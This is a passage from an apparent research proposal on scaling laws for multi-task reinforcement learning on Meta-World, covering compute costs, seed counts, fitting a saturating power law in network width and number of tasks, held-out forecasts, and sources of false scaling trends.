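Another configuration would pair a large actor with small critics. An agent with an actor of width 4096 and two critics of width 256 has about 34 million hidden weights, while an agent whose three networks are all 2048 wide has 25 million. A law based on total weights therefore predicts that the first agent will do slightly better. If critic size is what matters, the first agent should do about as well as one whose networks are all 256 wide. The difference between these predictions is probably large enough for ten runs to show which is right.

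### The cost in steps and machine time

Five widths, three suites and ten seeds make 150 runs under the first budget. The second budget adds 100 runs, and the critic experiment adds 50.

| Experiment | Tasks | Steps per run | Runs | Total steps | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps per task | 10 | 20M | 50 | 1.0B | 300 |
| Equal steps per task | 25 | 50M | 50 | 2.5B | 600 |
| Equal steps per task | 50 | 100M | 50 | 5.0B | 1,250 |
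| Equal total steps | 25 | 20M | 50 | 1.0B | 600 |
| Equal total steps | 50 | 20M | 50 | 1.0B | 1,250 |
| Critic alone | 10 | 20M | 50 | 1.0B | 300 |

The hours are estimates based on *Meta-World+*, where a run on one A100 graphics processor took about 6 hours with 10 tasks, 12 with 25 and 25 with 50. They are also based on the assumption that runs with the same number of updates take the same time. The total is 4,300 GPU-hours, or a little over three weeks on eight processors, before any tuning. The widest networks would probably take longer than estimated.

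Faster simulation would be of limited help. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (Joshi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MTBench, which rebuilds the 50 Meta-World tasks in a simulator that runs thousands of copies at once on a graphics processor. With ten tasks, PPO completed 200 million steps in about 22 minutes, while soft actor-critic took about 12 hours. Both used the same simulator, so most of the difference must come from the updates. Cutting soft actor-critic's updates to match PPO's running time left its success rate near zero.

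A second experiment with PPO would take little compute. Giving every run in the two main budgets ten times as many steps would bring the total to 105 billion, which would take eight days on one processor at the measured speed. Wide networks would probably take longer, because the PPO networks in MTBench had layers of only 256, 128 and 64 units. MTBench also uses a different robot arm and retuned rewards, so its results would need a separate curve.

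Joshi and colleagues also trained a version of PPO without a critic, which learns from the actual returns of whole episodes. Its success rate was 91% on MT10 and 74% on MT50, compared with 88% and 63% for ordinary PPO. Comparing how much the two versions gain from width could also test why size helps. If larger networks help mainly because the critic needs the capacity, the version without a critic should gain less.

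Their results are also a reason to use the same type of output layer in every suite. Giving each task its own output head raised PPO's success rate on MT50 from 63% to 74% but made no clear difference on MT10. A researcher who used separate heads only for the larger suite could mistake their benefit for an effect of the number of tasks.

### How much ten seeds can show

Suppose the success rate has a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds. This is not much on MT10, because an agent that always solves the same seven tasks, never solves two, and solves the last one in half of its runs would vary that much.

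An average over ten seeds then has a standard error of 5/√10, or 1.6 points. The difference between two widths has a standard error of √2 times that, or 2.2 points. If the wider network scores 2 points higher, the 95% interval for the true gain runs from about −2.7 to 6.7, so the researchers can't distinguish the result from no gain.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number of seeds from the error rates one is willing to accept. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% level, each width needs roughly

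n = 15.7 σ² / d²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With σ at 5 points, that is 16 runs for a 5-point gain and 98 for a 2-point gain. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating the noise from a small pilot, say of ten seeds, before fixing the number. The narrowest MT10 agents would be a natural choice, although wider networks may vary more.

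Results from fewer seeds can be very misleading. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings, split into two groups of five. The two groups' learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016).

A sweep over several widths detects a steady trend better than any single comparison. With ten seeds at each of four widths, the slope of a fitted straight line has a standard error of 0.7 points per fourfold increase in N. A steady gain of 2 points per fourfold increase would be almost three standard errors from zero, even though no two neighbouring widths would clearly differ.

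Forecasts are less precise because they go beyond the data. On a typical saturating curve with ten seeds, the difference between the forecast and the result at width 4096 would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so the experiment could refute the claim of 5-point accuracy but not confirm it. About 36 seeds per width would reduce the margin to 3 points, enough to confirm the claim if the forecast were off by less than 2. Averaging the forecast errors over the three suites would reduce the margin to a little over 3 points, but a high forecast in one suite could then cancel out a low one in another.

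### One equation for size and number of tasks

The saturating power law can have different constants in each suite:

S(N, K) = S_max(K) − a(K) N^(−b(K))

S(N, K) is the success rate on the ten shared tasks after training on K tasks. The ceiling S_max and the starting gap a may well change with K. If the exponent b stays the same, each doubling of N closes the same fraction of the remaining gap in every suite, and researchers could reuse b from a small suite on a larger one.

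The equation is fairly simple to fit. For any given b, it is linear in N^(−b), so ordinary least squares finds the best S_max and a. The researchers can repeat this over a fine grid of values for b and keep the value that fits best. The result then doesn't depend on the starting values of a search, as it could when Li and colleagues fitted more complicated laws.

The harder problem is that four widths give only four average scores for fitting an equation with three constants. Three scores are normally enough to fix the constants, which leaves one degree of freedom for detecting a bad fit. Running 100 seeds instead of ten makes the averages more precise but doesn't add data points to the fit.

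More widths would help. Seven widths from 256 to 2048, each about 1.4 times the previous one, would leave four degrees of freedom. Using six seeds for each width would require 42 runs per suite instead of 40.

To test whether b is the same in all suites, the researchers fit the equation twice, once with a separate b for each suite and once with a shared b. For each fit, they divide each average's error by its standard error, square the results and add them up. Sharing b cannot lower this total. If the true exponents are equal, the total should rise by more than about 6 in only 5% of experiments.

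This test would miss quite large differences between exponents. For the earlier invented curve, with S_max = 0.85, a = 0.35 and b = 0.45, ten seeds at each of four widths would estimate b with a standard error of about 0.14. Adding the fifth width after the forecast has been scored would reduce this to 0.10. Even then, the experiment could not reliably distinguish an exponent of 0.45 in one suite from 0.65 in another. A non-significant difference would therefore be weak evidence that the exponents are equal.

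Exponents are hard to estimate even from smoother data. *M3* (2026), a study of models of financial markets, fitted a law to 20 losses from five model sizes and four amounts of data. The 95% interval for one exponent was 0.26 to 0.51, and the paper notes that this interval leaves out variation between training runs because each configuration ran only once.

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports much narrower intervals, such as 0.38 ± 0.04, by resampling three seeds. But three seeds can produce only ten distinct resamples, so these intervals may be too narrow.

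A shared exponent could also forecast well without being exactly right. For vision-language models, *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) compared a law in which two kinds of scale act separately with one in which they interact. The simpler law predicted left-out configurations at least as well as the more complex one. The Meta-World researchers should likewise forecast with both versions of their equation and compare the errors.

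### Holding out the largest width and the largest suite

The main test is to fit the equation without the results at width 4096, then predict them. A test that left out a middle width would be much easier to pass, because the equation would only be interpolating between known scores. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, impossible predictions below 0 or above 1 appeared only when the smallest or largest level was left out.

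This test is needed even if an equation fits the smaller networks well. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) compared several equations on language models trained on short stories. Their own equation fitted all the data slightly better than the best existing one (an error of 0.076 compared with 0.085). When they held out the runs with the most compute, its error was more than twice that of the existing equation (0.183 compared with 0.079). On most of their other datasets, their equation extrapolated best.

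The forecast also has to be more accurate than simple baselines, such as predicting that width 4096 will score the same as width 2048 or extending a straight line in log N. The table uses the same invented curve, with no noise in the scores. The success rates up to width 2048 are 50.0%, 66.2%, 74.9% and 79.6%, and the true rate at width 4096 is 82.1%.

| Forecast for width 4096 | Success rate | Error |
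|---|---|---|
| Saturating power law | 82.1% | 0 |
| No further gain | 79.6% | 2.5 points too low |
| Straight line in log N | 92.1% | 10 points too high |

Ten seeds would normally be enough to rule out the straight line, but not to show that the saturating law is better than predicting no gain, because detecting a 2.5-point gain would take about 63 runs per width. A correct prediction on a flat part of the curve would therefore be little evidence for the law.

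Hiding widths 2048 and 4096 together would test a longer forecast and raise the expected gain to 7 points. But it would leave only three scores to fit three constants, and the forecast's standard error would be about 6 points. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) makes the same point for losses. The uncertainty grows with the forecast's distance on a log scale, and estimating the curve's limit adds to it.

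Hiding MT50 is a separate test because it varies K, the number of tasks, instead of N. A simple forecast continues the trend in log K. If agents of one width succeed on 75% of the shared tasks after training on MT10 and 79% after training on 25 tasks, the forecast for MT50 is 82%. The margin of error would be about 7 points, and two suites are too few to show whether the trend is linear in log K. The rival forecast is that agents trained on MT50 will score the same as those trained on 25 tasks.

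A more practical version of this test would train MT50 agents at only two widths, say 256 and 1024, and take b from the smaller suites. Those two scores would then be enough to determine S_max and a. If the forecast for width 4096 is accurate, researchers could use about 20 small runs to plan a large agent for a new suite.

Every forecast should come with an interval, and the researchers should report how often the results fall inside it. Bryant and Liu warn that the usual bootstrap, which refits the curve to resampled data, makes intervals too narrow. It accounts for uncertainty in the fitted curve, but not for the scatter of new results around the curve or the possibility that the equation is wrong. They instead fit the equation to the smaller runs, record its errors on larger ones, and use the spread of those errors to set the interval. A 90% interval built this way needs at least 19 errors.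 Ten tasks in each of three suites could supply 30, although errors on tasks that share a network aren't independent.

Intervals can have good coverage just because they are wide, so *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026) also uses an interval score, where lower is better. For a 90% interval, the score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside the interval. If the result is 82%, an interval from 70% to 80% scores 10 + 20 × 2 = 50, one from 60% to 84% scores 24, and one from 78% to 86% scores 8.

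The experiment would produce only five held-out averages at width 4096, three from the first budget and two from the second. Correct 90% intervals would contain all five about 59% of the time, so one miss would not be alarming. Separate forecasts for each task would show whether the forecast of the average is accurate only because errors on individual tasks cancel out.

### False laws and false plateaus

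Some mistakes make a law look better than it is, and others make larger networks look useless. The researchers can check for signs of most of these mistakes.

| Cause | What it looks like | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Score ceiling | Gains shrink as success nears 100% | Wider networks still learn faster, or still improve on unsolved tasks |
| Too little training | Large networks level off | Their learning curves are still rising at the end |
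| Untuned large networks | Scores level off or fall at the largest sizes | Another learning rate removes the plateau |
| Changed batch size | The curve bends where the batch size changes | A smaller network's score also moves with the new batch size |
| Best checkpoints | Sizes with unstable runs gain the most | The gain shrinks when every run uses its final score |
| Convenient size range | A very good fit | Dropping the smallest or largest size changes the constants |
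| Missing failed runs | Smooth curves with little noise | The number of reported runs differs between sizes |

Kulak's 736-million-parameter model, which trained with smaller batches than the others, is an example of a plateau that could come from the batch size.

The choice of checkpoint can make a wider network appear better when it is not. McLean and colleagues test each agent about 100 times during training. If an agent's measured success rate fluctuates around a constant level with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 100 independent tests will be about 5 points too high. If the standard deviation is 3 points for a wider network, its best test will be about 7.5 points too high, so reporting the best test would show a gain of 2.5 points even if both networks were equally good. Joshi and colleagues avoid this by averaging over the last five rounds of training, and the researchers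 could fix a similar rule in advance.

Ceiling effects are a particular risk here because every agent is scored on the ten tasks of MT10, which good agents mostly solve. The researchers should therefore also report success on all the training tasks and the number of steps each agent needs to reach a fixed success rate. The number of steps can keep falling after the final scores level off.
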